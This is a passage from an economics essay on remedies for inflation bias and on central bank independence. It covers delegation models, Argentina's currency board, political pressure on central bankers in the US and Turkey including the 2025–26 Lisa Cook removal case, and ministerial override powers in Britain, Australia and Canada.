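Walsh's contract and Svensson's target do as well as full commitment when the government has measured the temptation correctly, but they are the worst remedies in the table when there is no temptation. The penalty still pushes inflation down by 2 points, to an average of −2 per cent, for no benefit. Rogoff's banker is less precise but safer, because a mistaken appointment raises the loss by only 0.6 compared with leaving things alone. Economists disagree so much about whether central bankers feel the temptation at all that there is good reason not to choose a remedy by how well it does in its best case.

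### What each remedy takes for granted

A fixed rule requires very little knowledge. If the rule is zero inflation, anyone can check whether it was met, and the officials' motives don't matter as long as someone enforces it. The drawback is that officials can't use what they know about an economic shock to adjust policy.

A rule that varies with the shock works only if the public can observe the shock too. Otherwise officials can call any year a bad one. Walsh's contract avoids this problem because the government needs to observe only the inflation rate. Walsh showed that the contract works even when the central bank has private information about the economy.

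Debelle and Fischer note that the government can adjust the contract for a banker whose preferences differ from society's, provided that it knows those preferences when it signs. If it does not, the banker may produce less inflation than society wants. Suppose the government offers the penalty of 4 to someone who turns out to have Rogoff's weight of 0.3. Average inflation will be −1.4 per cent and the expected loss about 8.5, which is worse than under the fixed rule. The penalty also has to matter as much to the banker as 4 units of social loss do, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure that. Somebody also has to collect the penalty, and the government may be reluctant to do so if it welcomed the inflation.

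No country pays its central banker by Walsh's formula, but Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged that New Zealand came closest in the mid-1990s. It had clear procedures for setting short-run targets and holding the bank to them, although Walsh added that nobody had yet really tested the system. The governor could lose the job, which is a cruder sanction than a fixed charge per point of inflation.

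Svensson considered targets much easier to put into practice than contracts. But if a target is set low enough to offset the bias, the bank will miss it on average. In the example, the bank overshoots by 2 points year after year while doing what its designers intended, and it has to explain this to a public that may reasonably take the target at face value. Svensson's *Inflation Forecast Targeting* addresses the further difficulty that central banks control inflation imperfectly. Targets are therefore hard to hit, and outsiders can't easily judge whether a miss was the bank's fault.

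Real targets also seem to work differently from the one in Svensson's model. When the British Chancellor sets a target of 2 per cent, the government presumably wants 2 per cent inflation. In the model, if the bank also aims for output above the natural rate, a target equal to the rate society wants changes nothing, and the loss stays at 10. On this account, Britain's target can remove the inflation bias only if the Bank of England does not share the government's wish for extra output, or if the target gives outsiders a standard for punishing a breach.

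Telling the bank to aim for the natural rate seems the simplest remedy, because it requires no fines, odd targets or unusual banker. It depends, however, on the bank's estimate of that rate. If the bank unknowingly aims 1 per cent too high, average inflation is 1 per cent and the loss is 7. The remedy also requires an agent who accepts the instruction, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an error was deliberate.

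### Why the conservative banker came back

After Walsh and Svensson, Rogoff's banker looked inferior to Walsh's contract and Svensson's target, because it reached 6.9 and they reached 6. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997) showed in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that this conclusion depends on the temptation being the same every year. In their model, employers and workers know something about the coming shock before they agree wages.

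Suppose, in the example, that everyone can see before they set wages that a poor harvest will cut output by 1 per cent. A banker under Walsh's contract will want to offset the fall with inflation. People know this and allow for an extra 1 per cent inflation in their wage bargains, so the banker creates 1 per cent inflation and output still falls by 1 per cent. The penalty of 4 cancels the average temptation to inflate, but not the part that varies with the harvest. With a weight of 0.3 and a penalty adjusted to match, the banker would create only 0.3 per cent inflation.

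The government could avoid all of this with a penalty that varied with the news. But Herrendorf and Lockwood show that when it cannot set such a penalty, a conservative banker can be useful even alongside a contract, an inflation target and an employment target. Svensson found something similar for economies in which unemployment persists from year to year. In those economies, a constant target or contract removes only the average bias. A target that varies with the state of the economy removes the rest but leaves inflation too variable, which a conservative banker can correct.

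### Leaving a way out

Every remedy so far depends on the designers knowing what kinds of shock to expect. Rogoff criticises later economists, including John Taylor and Svensson, for suggesting that the right rule would remove the need to choose between credibility and flexibility. He argues that Taylor's original formula now assumes too high an interest rate and gives too little weight to output, and that it would have worked badly as law in the fifteen years before he wrote. But a formula that officials can revise again allows the opportunism that Kydland and Prescott feared.

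One answer, recommended by Flood and Isard, is to combine a simple rule that the public can easily check with discretion for unforeseen events. This discretion lowers output slightly in ordinary years. If one year in ten is an emergency, with booms as likely as slumps, people in the example will expect inflation of about 0.1 per cent every year, and output will be about 0.1 per cent lower in the nine years when the bank keeps inflation at zero. The loss is small compared with the benefit of being able to act in the tenth year, provided that officials do not declare emergencies whenever it suits them.

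Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, as Debelle and Fischer describe it, deals with that risk by having the government appoint a conservative banker whom it can overrule only by accepting a penalty. Take Rogoff's banker with a weight of 0.3, hold expected inflation at 0.6 per cent for simplicity, and suppose that the penalty is 4. The government would gain about 1 by overruling the banker in a year without a shock, and about 3 after a shock of −2. Both gains are smaller than the penalty, so it leaves the banker alone.

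After a shock of −6, the banker would choose inflation of about 2 per cent and the government would prefer 4.3. Taking over would be worth almost 11 to the government, well above the cost. The banker foresees this and raises inflation to about 2.9 per cent, just enough that taking over is no longer worth the cost. The government never uses its power, but the threat makes the banker respond more than proportionately to large shocks.

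The penalty for overriding the banker has to lie within a certain range. If it were below 1 in this example, the government would step in even in quiet years, and most of the inflation bias would return. If it were very high, the banker would ignore the threat, and the result would be the same as under Rogoff's original arrangement. The banker must also be able to predict when the government would step in, which is harder in a political crisis than in a model.

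Rogoff believes that in the financial crisis of 2008, central banks helped to make the recession deeper and longer by being slow to set aside their usual policy. His point about design is that an escape clause is of little use if officials have spent years proving that they will never need it. Other economists may well give more weight to the collapse of the banks, but that point does not depend on how much of the recession was the central banks' fault.

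### Making rules slow to change

In the last paragraph of their 1977 paper, Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate the rules for monetary and fiscal policy, with each new rule taking effect only after two years. They thought this would make discretionary policy "all but impossible". They also wanted the rules to be simple enough for anyone to notice a breach.

Because of the delay, workers with one-year wage agreements have bargained again and allowed for a new rule by the time it starts, so a legislature that votes for more inflation gets no extra jobs from them. It can still choose more inflation if voters want it, as long as it gives notice. This makes the delay unusually compatible with democratic control, because elected politicians lose only the ability to surprise people. The delay protects people with longer contracts less, and someone who holds a ten-year government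 bond can still lose heavily from a change announced two years ahead.

The drawback is the same inflexibility as before. If the rule in force is zero inflation, the expected loss in the example is 8, and a legislature that sees a bad shock cannot help for two years. A rule that specifies how to respond to shocks could reduce the loss to 6, but the public could no longer check it at a glance. Kydland and Prescott allowed for faster changes in emergencies but did not say who would declare one. That person would hold much of the discretion that the delay was supposed to remove.

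### Argentina's currency board

Argentina tried something close to a fixed rule from 1991 to early 2002. Inflation had passed 2,000 per cent in 1990, and few people had reason to believe another promise from the central bank. The Convertibility Law of 1991 tied the currency to the US dollar, at a rate that became one peso to the dollar, and required the central bank to hold foreign reserves against the money it issued. Economists call this arrangement a currency board. The central bank lost nearly all power to create money at its own discretion, and by the mid-1990s inflation was in low single figures.

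Under the rule, the government could neither devalue nor cut interest rates in response to a bad shock. In the late 1990s the dollar rose, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentine goods became expensive abroad, and a recession that had begun in 1998 dragged on. People began withdrawing their money from the banks. In December 2001 the government restricted withdrawals and stopped paying much of its debt, and in January 2002 it ended the peso's link to the dollar. The peso lost more than two-thirds of its value within the year. Heavy government borrowing also contributed to the collapse.

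The example shows how a rule can hold for years and then fail. Suppose that breaking the zero-inflation rule adds a penalty of 20 to the government's loss. After a shock of −2, breaking the rule would reduce the loss before the penalty from 16 to 8. That reduction is smaller than the penalty, so the government keeps the rule. After a shock of −6, the loss before the penalty would fall from 64 to 32, a reduction larger than the penalty, so the government gives up the rule.

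Doubt about a rule can have the same effect as a larger shock. Suppose the shock of −2 lasts, and people who have seen it come to expect that the government will give in and allow 4 per cent inflation, and set wages accordingly. If the government now holds inflation at zero, output falls to 6 per cent below its natural rate and the loss is 64. Allowing 4 per cent inflation reduces the loss to 32, so the government gives in, as people expected, even though it would have kept to the rule if they had not doubted it.

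Governments can therefore abandon strict rules too, but without a planned way to do it. Many Argentines had borrowed in dollars because they trusted the law, and their debts made the law harder to break and the eventual break more destructive. Lohmann's override is meant to let a government depart from the usual policy while doing so would still cause little harm. It is unclear whether anyone would have trusted an Argentine promise with a written escape clause in 1991. After inflation of over 2,000 per cent, a government might accept the risk of a later collapse in order to be believed at all.

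### An agent who does not share the principal's preferences

Here, society does better by its own standards when it delegates to an agent whose preferences differ from its own, although people usually look for someone who wants what they want. An agent with exactly society's preferences and full discretion produces a loss of 10, the same loss that delegation was supposed to reduce. An agent who cares less about output reduces the loss to 6.9, and one who does not want the extra output reduces it to 6.

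The principle also holds, in another form, for Walsh's contract. The banker starts with society's preferences, but the penalty gives the banker a different objective. Hall preferred the contract and explained why by analogy with the courts. A judge deciding on a sentence may be too lenient, because the crime has already happened and punishment can no longer deter it. Appointing tough judges would correct this, but they might also convict innocent people. Similarly, a tough central banker guards against surprise inflation but also neglects recessions. An agent's character affects every decision the agent makes, including those where the principal didn't need someone with a different character.

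A dissenting agent helps only under certain conditions. If nobody acted in advance on what they expected the agent to do, or if society did not want output above the natural rate, the best weight for the banker would be society's own weight of 1. Even when those conditions hold, an agent who cares less about output than society does is useful only up to a point, and one who cares less about inflation makes matters worse from the start. The government also has to know the agent's preferences before it hands over the decision, which is hard when every candidate has reason to sound tough on inflation.

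Even a good choice of remedy leaves the principal dissatisfied for most of the agent's term. Under Rogoff's banker, people expect 0.6 per cent inflation, and in a year without shocks the banker delivers it. But wages are fixed by then, so the government would prefer 1.3 per cent.

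## Protecting the agent from the government that appointed it

A government that wants more inflation than its central banker delivers can dismiss the banker, appoint someone more tolerant of inflation or change the banker's instructions. McCallum raised this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He argued that a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation cannot keep one about its central banker either, so contracts "merely relocate" the commitment problem.

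McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, defends central bank independence because looser policy creates jobs within two or three months but raises inflation only after a year or two, which tempts impatient politicians to loosen too often. But he doubts that a government can create a commitment by handing the decision to someone it still controls.

### What it costs to change the banker's terms

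Jensen (1997) turned the objection into a model in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. Rotondi (2000) sets out and disputes that model in a paper of the same title. In the model, the government first announces a penalty that the banker will pay for inflation, as in Walsh's contract. Employers and workers then agree on wages. After that, the government may change the penalty, and finally the banker sets inflation.

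Write the penalty as 2f for each percentage point of inflation. The government announces one value of f, called fᵃ, and may later enforce another. Changing it costs the government φ(f − fᵃ)², where φ measures how hard the arrangement is to alter. In the example used for the remedies, where society wants output 2 per cent above its natural rate, and leaving out shocks, inflation comes to

π = 2/(1 + 4φ)

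If φ is zero, the government announces Walsh's penalty of 4 and cancels it once wages are fixed. Everybody expects this, so inflation is 2 per cent, as it would be without a central banker. If φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 4.8 and later cuts it to 3.2, and inflation is 0.4 per cent. The government's loss, including the cost of changing the penalty, is then 4.8, compared with 8 under discretion and 4 under full commitment. Inflation reaches zero only if φ is infinite, which would mean that the government cared only about leaving the contract unchanged. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* reaches the same conclusion in a different model.

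Jensen's more surprising result is about reputation. Barro and Gordon assumed that a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation loses the public's trust for one period. Under that assumption, the table compares a government that sets policy itself with one that has delegated it.

| | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss in the next period | Weight on the next period needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
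| No delegation | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Delegation, φ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Delegation, φ = 10 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.98 |

Delegation reduces both the reward for cheating and the punishment for it, but the punishment shrinks faster. With φ at 1, distrust raises inflation to only 0.4 per cent instead of 2, so the government has less reason to avoid it. A government that gives the next period a weight of 0.7 could hold inflation at zero by itself but not through a banker. Jensen therefore concludes that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy unchanged.

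This criticism is limited. A government too impatient to keep any useful promise still does better with a central banker, because it ends up with lower inflation. Voters who get 0.4 per cent inflation instead of 2 per cent may not mind that the promise of zero has become less credible.

### Why an institution is harder to change than an interest rate

In Jensen's model, the government can rewrite the banker's contract after wages are fixed and before the banker acts. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, reply that changing the institution only has to be difficult while existing wage agreements last. A slow procedure for amending the central bank law would therefore work like Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay, except that it would delay a change in who decides. Rotondi reports that Jensen listed the length of wage contracts among the weaknesses of his assumptions.

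Changes to an institution are also easier to see. People may struggle to tell whether a low interest rate reflects an honest forecast or a favour to the government, but they can tell that the governor has lost the job. In some models, delegation can work if the public sees its terms, even when people cannot monitor policy. Jensen answers that this result depends on assuming the terms are public. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff similarly point out that a government could secretly compensate the banker for any penalty. This is a good point because much of the pressure on central banks happens in private conversations.

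Rotondi adds the central banker's own reputation. If people believe the banker will keep inflation low, the government has less to gain by tampering with the contract, so the deterrent against tampering can be strong without being prohibitive.

But suppose a law about the interest rate is exactly as hard to repeal as a law about the central bank. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, asks whether delegation would still be worth having. In his model, a government promises to pay a firm for a project but would rather not pay once the work is done. It can pass a law that is costly to repeal, and will then pay as long as paying costs no more than repeal. If everyone knows the project's value in advance, a law that fixes the payment works as well as one that lets an official decide, and McCallum is right. If the value becomes clear only later, a fixed payment is too generous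 for poor projects, whereas an official can reduce it. The government then has more reason to make the law hard to repeal, because the law protects a better decision.

Monetary policy fits the second case, since nobody can list every shock in advance. But Perino assumes that the official is not tempted to cheat the firm, so his result depends on finding such a person. He also cites work by Peter Moser, and by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, in which delegation is more credible when several political bodies with different preferences must agree to undo it.

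### Four protections and the ways round them

The banker's terms are hard to change largely because of particular legal provisions. These provisions protect against different things, though economists and lawyers treat them as a package.

**Long, staggered terms** stop a new government from replacing the whole committee. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). If every governor stayed to the end, a president would fill two seats in four years and have a majority only late in a second term. But many governors leave early, and a government can encourage them to by making the job unpleasant. The legislature can also add seats. The chair's position is less secure because the term as chair lasts only four years.

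Five of the twelve votes on interest rates belong to presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whom the White House does not appoint. McCallum described them in 2010 as generally tougher on inflation and better protected from Washington politics than the governors, and he opposed proposals in Congress to make them political appointees or take away their votes. However, the governors must approve the appointment of each bank president, so a US president who controls the board also gains some influence over these five votes. A single seat on the board can therefore matter more than its one vote.

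**Removal only for cause** prevents the government from dismissing an official for refusing to cut interest rates, but the government can get around this by finding another reason. How well the protection works depends on who decides what counts as a cause, who establishes the facts, and whether the official stays in office while the case is decided.

**A separate budget** keeps the legislature from cutting off the bank's funding. The Federal Reserve pays its expenses mainly from interest on the bonds it holds, so it does not need Congress to vote it money each year. It sends any surplus to the Treasury. Congress could change this arrangement by statute. A bank that spends without legislative approval is also easy to accuse of extravagance, and critics can use such accusations to pressure its leaders.

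**A ban on lending to government** prevents a finance ministry from making the central bank fund its deficit. The European Union's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. It may buy the same bonds from investors, and since 2015 it has done so on a very large scale. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in 2018, subject to safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from the trades alone whether a central bank is buying bonds because inflation is below target, which is its job, or to help an indebted ministry, which evades the ban. A government can also take the bank's profits early. Turkey did this in 2019, when its central bank brought forward its annual payment to the Treasury and a new law also let the bank hand over accumulated reserves.

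### Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns

These protections do little when the central banker gives in to political pressure. Richard Nixon made Arthur Burns, one of his advisers, chair of the Federal Reserve in 1970. Nixon feared that high interest rates would cost him the 1972 election. According to AP, Burns has taken much of the blame for keeping rates low and letting inflation accelerate.

Nixon never dismissed Burns, but he pressed him in private, and White House recordings preserve some of these conversations. In 1971 his aides planted a false story in the press that Burns wanted a higher salary while urging wage restraint on everyone else. They also spread word that the president might enlarge the board, which would have diluted Burns's influence.

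Consumer prices rose by 3.4 per cent during 1972, the election year, when price controls were holding them down. They rose by 8.7 per cent in 1973 and 12.3 per cent in 1974. Burns was not to blame for all of this, because the controls came off and oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. He also doubted that tight money could stop inflation without doing more harm than the country would accept, so he might have kept interest rates low even without pressure from the president. Nobody can say how much of the inflation came from that pressure and how much from bad economics.

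Burns and Volcker had much the same legal protection from dismissal, but they differed greatly in actual independence. Burns did not need that protection while he was doing roughly what Nixon wanted. Volcker later raised the Federal Reserve's interest rate to nearly 20 per cent. Unemployment rose to nearly 11 per cent, and there were protests around the country. By the mid-1980s, inflation was back in low single figures.

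### Turkey's dismissed governors

Turkey gave its central bank control of interest rates in 2001 and forbade it to lend to the Treasury. Decrees in 2018 gave the president the power to appoint the governor and removed the guaranteed five-year term from the bank's statute. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who has long maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors in less than two years.

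| Governor | Dismissed | Bank's interest rate at the time | Latest annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 24% | about 16% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 10.25% | about 12% |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 19% | about 16% |

Çetinkaya had resisted calls for lower rates, and Erdoğan said afterwards that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions. Uysal cut rates steeply and lost his job when the lira fell to record lows. Ağbal then raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent in a little over four months. Erdoğan removed him two days after the last increase, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets opened.

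The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19 to 14 per cent between September and December 2021. Annual inflation rose from just under 20 per cent in September to 36 per cent in December and 85.5 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere that year, but euro area inflation peaked below 11 per cent. The Turkish bank still kept cutting, to 8.5 per cent by February 2023. After the May 2023 elections, Erdoğan appointed a new economic team, and the bank raised its rate to 50 per cent by March 2024.

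The reply to McCallum that dismissals are visible only partly works here. Investors noticed each dismissal and sold the lira, so interfering did harm Erdoğan. But he was willing to accept that harm, and no other body was able or prepared to stop him.

*Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models policy that swings in this way. The bank wants low inflation in every future year, but in the current year it faces political pressure to raise output, and outsiders cannot observe how strong that pressure is. Left to itself, the bank chooses inflation in proportion to the pressure, so if ordinary pressure leads to 2 per cent, twice the pressure leads to 4. No court enforces the bank's promises, so only the public's expectations and the conduct of later central bankers can discipline it.

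If the public could see the pressure on the bank, the best arrangement would allow a little more inflation when pressure was high and return to normal straight afterwards. Because the pressure is hidden, a bank could always claim that it had been severe, so the best self-enforcing arrangement caps inflation instead. A bank that stays below the cap keeps the public's trust. After a breach, people expect high inflation, and the cap returns only once inflation has risen above a certain floor. If extreme pressure is rare enough, a strict cap is worthwhile even though the bank will occasionally break it.

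On this account, an outbreak of high inflation can be part of a working arrangement. Turkey did change course only after extremely high inflation. But the model's explanation is less convincing there, because after 2023 the bank tried to regain trust by raising interest rates rather than by showing that it had inflated enough. The model also leaves out dismissals, and a government that can replace the governor at will can keep the pressure high for years.

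### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Donald Trump tested the removal protection in the United States on 25 August 2025, when he told Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, that he was removing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Trump relied on a letter from William Pulte, a federal housing official, which alleged that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. The administration says she described each of two homes, in Michigan and Georgia, as her principal residence. Cook denies fraud, and her lawyers say she declared the Georgia property as a vacation home (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026).

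Trump had been demanding lower interest rates, and removing Cook would have let him nominate a replacement. She sued, and on 9 September a federal district court ordered that she stay in office for the time being. The court found it likely that conduct before taking office could not be a "cause" for removal and that she had not had a fair chance to respond. Six days later an appeals court refused to suspend the order, with one of three judges dissenting.

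In early 2026 the Justice Department sought to investigate Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, over his brief testimony about an expensive renovation of its buildings. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*. Such an investigation can put pressure on an official even without a charge, because mounting a defense takes time and money, and it can also deter later officials.

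Trump then used his undisputed power to nominate a new chair. His nominee, Kevin Warsh, succeeded Powell in May 2026, after Powell's term as chair ended. Warsh said that his top priority was to get inflation back to 2 per cent.

### What the Supreme Court decided and left open

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in two removal cases. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, it held six to three that the president may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will. This overturned the precedent that had protected them for decades (Mueller 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now*). In *Trump v. Cook*, it held five to four that Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her case continued.

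The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority rejected the government's argument that only the president could judge what counts as cause. It held that courts may review the president's reasons and keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. Without that second power, a president could remove someone unlawfully, fill the seat and pay compensation years later. The Court also held that Congress may constitutionally protect governors from removal at will, and that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which Cook had not had.

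The ruling left four matters undecided:

- Whether Cook did what the administration alleges. No court has yet established the facts.
- Whether mortgage fraud before taking office, if proved, would justify removing a governor.
- What "cause" means. The Court rejected the government's definition, which covered any concern about a person's conduct or fitness, as too lenient. It rejected Cook's, which was limited to grounds such as neglect of duty and malfeasance, as too strict. It said only that the threshold is "substantial" and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.
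- What kind of hearing a governor must have. It need not resemble a trial, and written evidence may be enough.

A footnote observed that nothing prevents Trump from "trying again" with proper notice and a chance to reply.

The constitutional protection is also less settled than the result suggests. The government had not challenged it in this case, but the majority ruled on it anyway because it thought silence would cast doubt on a major financial institution on the day other agencies lost their protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and thought the question needed more than a few paragraphs. Justice Clarence Thomas would have either left the question undecided or struck the protection down. Kathryn Judge, a Columbia University law professor interviewed by AP, thinks the Federal Reserve is weaker for being the only agency in Washington that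 still has this independence.

### Since the ruling

Trump promised immediate action after the ruling. In September the Federal Reserve, chaired by Warsh, raised interest rates, and Trump said Warsh should have voted against the increase. In October he set up a committee to advise him on whether there was cause to remove Cook, and ordered a closed hearing at the White House for 5 November (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). Krishna Guha, an analyst at Evercore ISI, thought Trump believed a hostile board was constraining the chair he had chosen.

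The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump appointed to lead another agency; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for Labor Secretary. After the hearing was postponed to 14 December, Cook's lawyers announced in mid-November that she would not attend because they believed the outcome was already decided. The administration had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Her lawsuit is back in the district court.

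The Supreme Court required a chance to respond but did not explicitly require an impartial panel. If the courts accept a hearing before the president's own appointees, a future president will know which steps to follow. The protection will then depend almost entirely on how strictly judges define cause.

So far the pressure has not led to lower interest rates. The Federal Reserve left them unchanged in October, and *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), a German investors' report, says Cook was one of two members who voted for an immediate increase. In early December, observers expected another rise at the 8–9 December meeting, while Trump was still calling for cuts. Inflation had been above target for some time before the committee acted, and we cannot know what it would have done without the threats.

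Courts also do not supervise private contacts between the president and the Fed chair. Trump said on 3 December that Warsh had telephoned him that morning to praise the economy. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him to praise strong US* (2026) reports that the two have spoken several times since May, and that the calls Trump has revealed do not appear in the Federal Reserve's published calendars. Powell had disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. A private call does not prove improper influence, but after Burns, it is reasonable to want a record of such calls.

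### Who defends an independent central bank

Adam Posen argued in 1995 that a law alone cannot keep a central bank independent. In Rotondi's summary, Posen held that low inflation also requires a coalition in society committed to protecting the bank, with the financial community as its crucial member. Lenders have an obvious interest because they lose from unexpected inflation. A government that attacks the bank can expect organised opposition where such groups are strong, but the same statute may give very little protection where they are weak. Rotondi notes that Posen offered no formal model and that Alberto Alesina disputed his statistical evidence.

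The American rulings give Posen some support. The Federal Trade Commission lost its protection on the same day the Federal Reserve kept its own, and the Court cited worry about a leading financial institution as part of its reason for settling the question. But the majority based its constitutional argument on history, chiefly that of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had some independence from politicians. That history is also a reason not to rely too heavily on legal protection, since Congress let the First Bank's charter lapse in 1811 and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's in 1832.

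Voters who dislike inflation may not defend the central bank. High prices contributed to the Republicans' loss of control of Congress in November 2026, yet Trump went on demanding lower interest rates, which he could present as relief for households with loans. In Turkey, Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 with inflation at about 40 per cent. People can resent rising prices without connecting them to the dismissal of a central banker two years earlier, whereas bond investors have good reason to connect a dismissal with future inflation on the day it happens.

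Posen's argument also suggests one source of the cost in Jensen's model, since a government may hesitate to change the banker's terms for fear that powerful people would punish it. But Posen expected a bank that depends on the financial community for its defence to set the policy that community wants, which may mean lower inflation and more job losses than the rest of the public would choose.

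## Keeping the agent accountable and the delegation reversible

The protections that stop a government from pressing its central bank for low interest rates also make it harder to correct a bank that sets them badly. Elected bodies keep some control by making the bank explain itself in public, and several governments also hold a legal power to overrule it. Both can weaken the promise of low inflation, though public explanation weakens it much less.

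### Targets, votes, letters and hearings

A published inflation target lets outsiders see whether the bank is doing its job, but it adds little credibility if the government can raise it at any moment. The British Treasury has to restate the target at least once a year, so a Chancellor could in principle raise it while wage agreements based on the old one were still running, though none has. In Canada the government and the central bank renew the target every five years, which is longer than most wage agreements last. Between renewals, the Bank of Canada is independent only in choosing its instruments, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Don't Take It for Granted* (2025). Canadians who want a different target may have to wait several years.

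Under New Zealand's 1989 Act, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank signed a public, contract-like Policy Targets Agreement, and the minister could seek the governor's dismissal for failing to meet it. The first agreement, in March 1990, called for inflation between 0 and 2 per cent by the end of 1992. A new government delayed the deadline by a year, and a 1996 agreement widened the range to 0–3 per cent. Elections could therefore change the goal, but only through public documents. The threat of dismissal was weaker than it looked, since the governor, Don Brash, kept his job when inflation, excluding unusual price changes, went slightly above 2 per cent in the mid-1990s. In 2019 a committee took over monetary policy decisions from the governor, and a remit from the minister replaced the agreement.

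British law requires the Bank of England to publish its decisions and the minutes of its meetings, which show how each member voted. A Treasury observer may attend and speak but not vote, according to the Bank's summary of the 1998 Act. Published votes and reasons help people tell an honest forecast from a favour to the government. But a government can also use the published votes to see which members to pressure. Trump could complain about Warsh's vote for higher interest rates in September 2026 because the Federal Reserve names its voters. The European Central Bank does not publish individual votes, partly to shield the national governors on its council from pressure at home.

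When British inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining the miss, what the committee is doing about it and how long a return to target should take. The first letter came in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 per cent. Andrew Bailey wrote a series of them as inflation rose above 11 per cent in 2022, and he remained governor. The letter carries no penalty, so it hardly reduces the Bank's independence, and it may even help credibility by giving people a forecast they can check later. The weakness is that the Bank writes the explanation itself, and Barro and Gordon had already noted how easily officials can blame inflation on events.

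Hearings let legislators ask their own questions. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year, and the president of the European Central Bank normally appears before a committee of the European Parliament every quarter. Legislators cannot change the interest rate at these hearings, so hearings too do little harm to the central bank's credibility, unless legislators threaten to change the law. How much legislators learn depends on their expertise. The European Central Bank has more than 400 full-time economists, while the Parliament usually relies on about four commissioned reports for each quarterly hearing.

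### Three powers to overrule the bank

British, Australian and Canadian ministers can go further and take over the decision for a time.

Until 1998 the British Treasury could direct the Bank of England under a general power dating from 1946. The *Bank of England Act 1998* removed monetary policy from that power, but section 19 gave the Treasury a narrower power over it. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) lists four Treasury powers of direction, including this one. To use it, the Treasury must consult the governor and be satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" and the public interest require an order. The order takes effect at once, and while it lasts the Bank's statutory objectives, including price stability, do not apply. It lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do, though section 19 does not forbid a second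 order. The 28 days stop running while Parliament is dissolved or in a long recess, so a Treasury that acted at the start of an election campaign could direct policy for more than 28 days without a vote.

The Australian procedure has more steps, set out in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy* (AustLII). The bank's board and the Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Treasurer may then ask the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice, to determine the policy by order. The government must tell the board that it accepts responsibility for the policy, and both sides' statements go to Parliament.

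Canada adopted its override after a fight over a governor. James Coyne had kept money tight in the late 1950s, when unemployment was high, and the government wanted him out. *To the next level* recounts that the House of Commons passed a bill in 1961 to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne took this as a vindication and resigned, according to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took office on an understanding that became known as "dual responsibility", under which the Bank makes policy, but the minister can direct it and must then answer for the result. Parliament wrote this into law in 1967. The Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires a directive to be in writing, in specific terms and for a specified period, so a minister cannot use this power to hint at lower interest rates and leave the governor to take the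 blame.

| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Treasury | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Finance minister, with the cabinet's approval |
| Grounds | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Disagreement that talks have failed to settle | Disagreement despite regular consultation |
| Publicity | Order goes to Parliament | Order and both sides' statements go to Parliament within 15 sitting days | Immediate publication, and Parliament receives it within 15 days, or 15 sitting days if in recess |
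| Vote in Parliament | Both Houses, within 28 days | None | None |
| Time limit | Three months | None in the section | Set in the directive |
| Use | None known | None by 2024 | None known |

These powers resemble the override in Lohmann's model, which carries a penalty for the government that uses it. Here the penalty is public embarrassment. A power that no government has used may still influence the bank. It may also have gone unused because ministers got what they wanted in private, as Nixon tried to do with Burns, or because no disagreement was serious enough. The public record would look the same in all three cases.

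### Australia's attempt to give up its override

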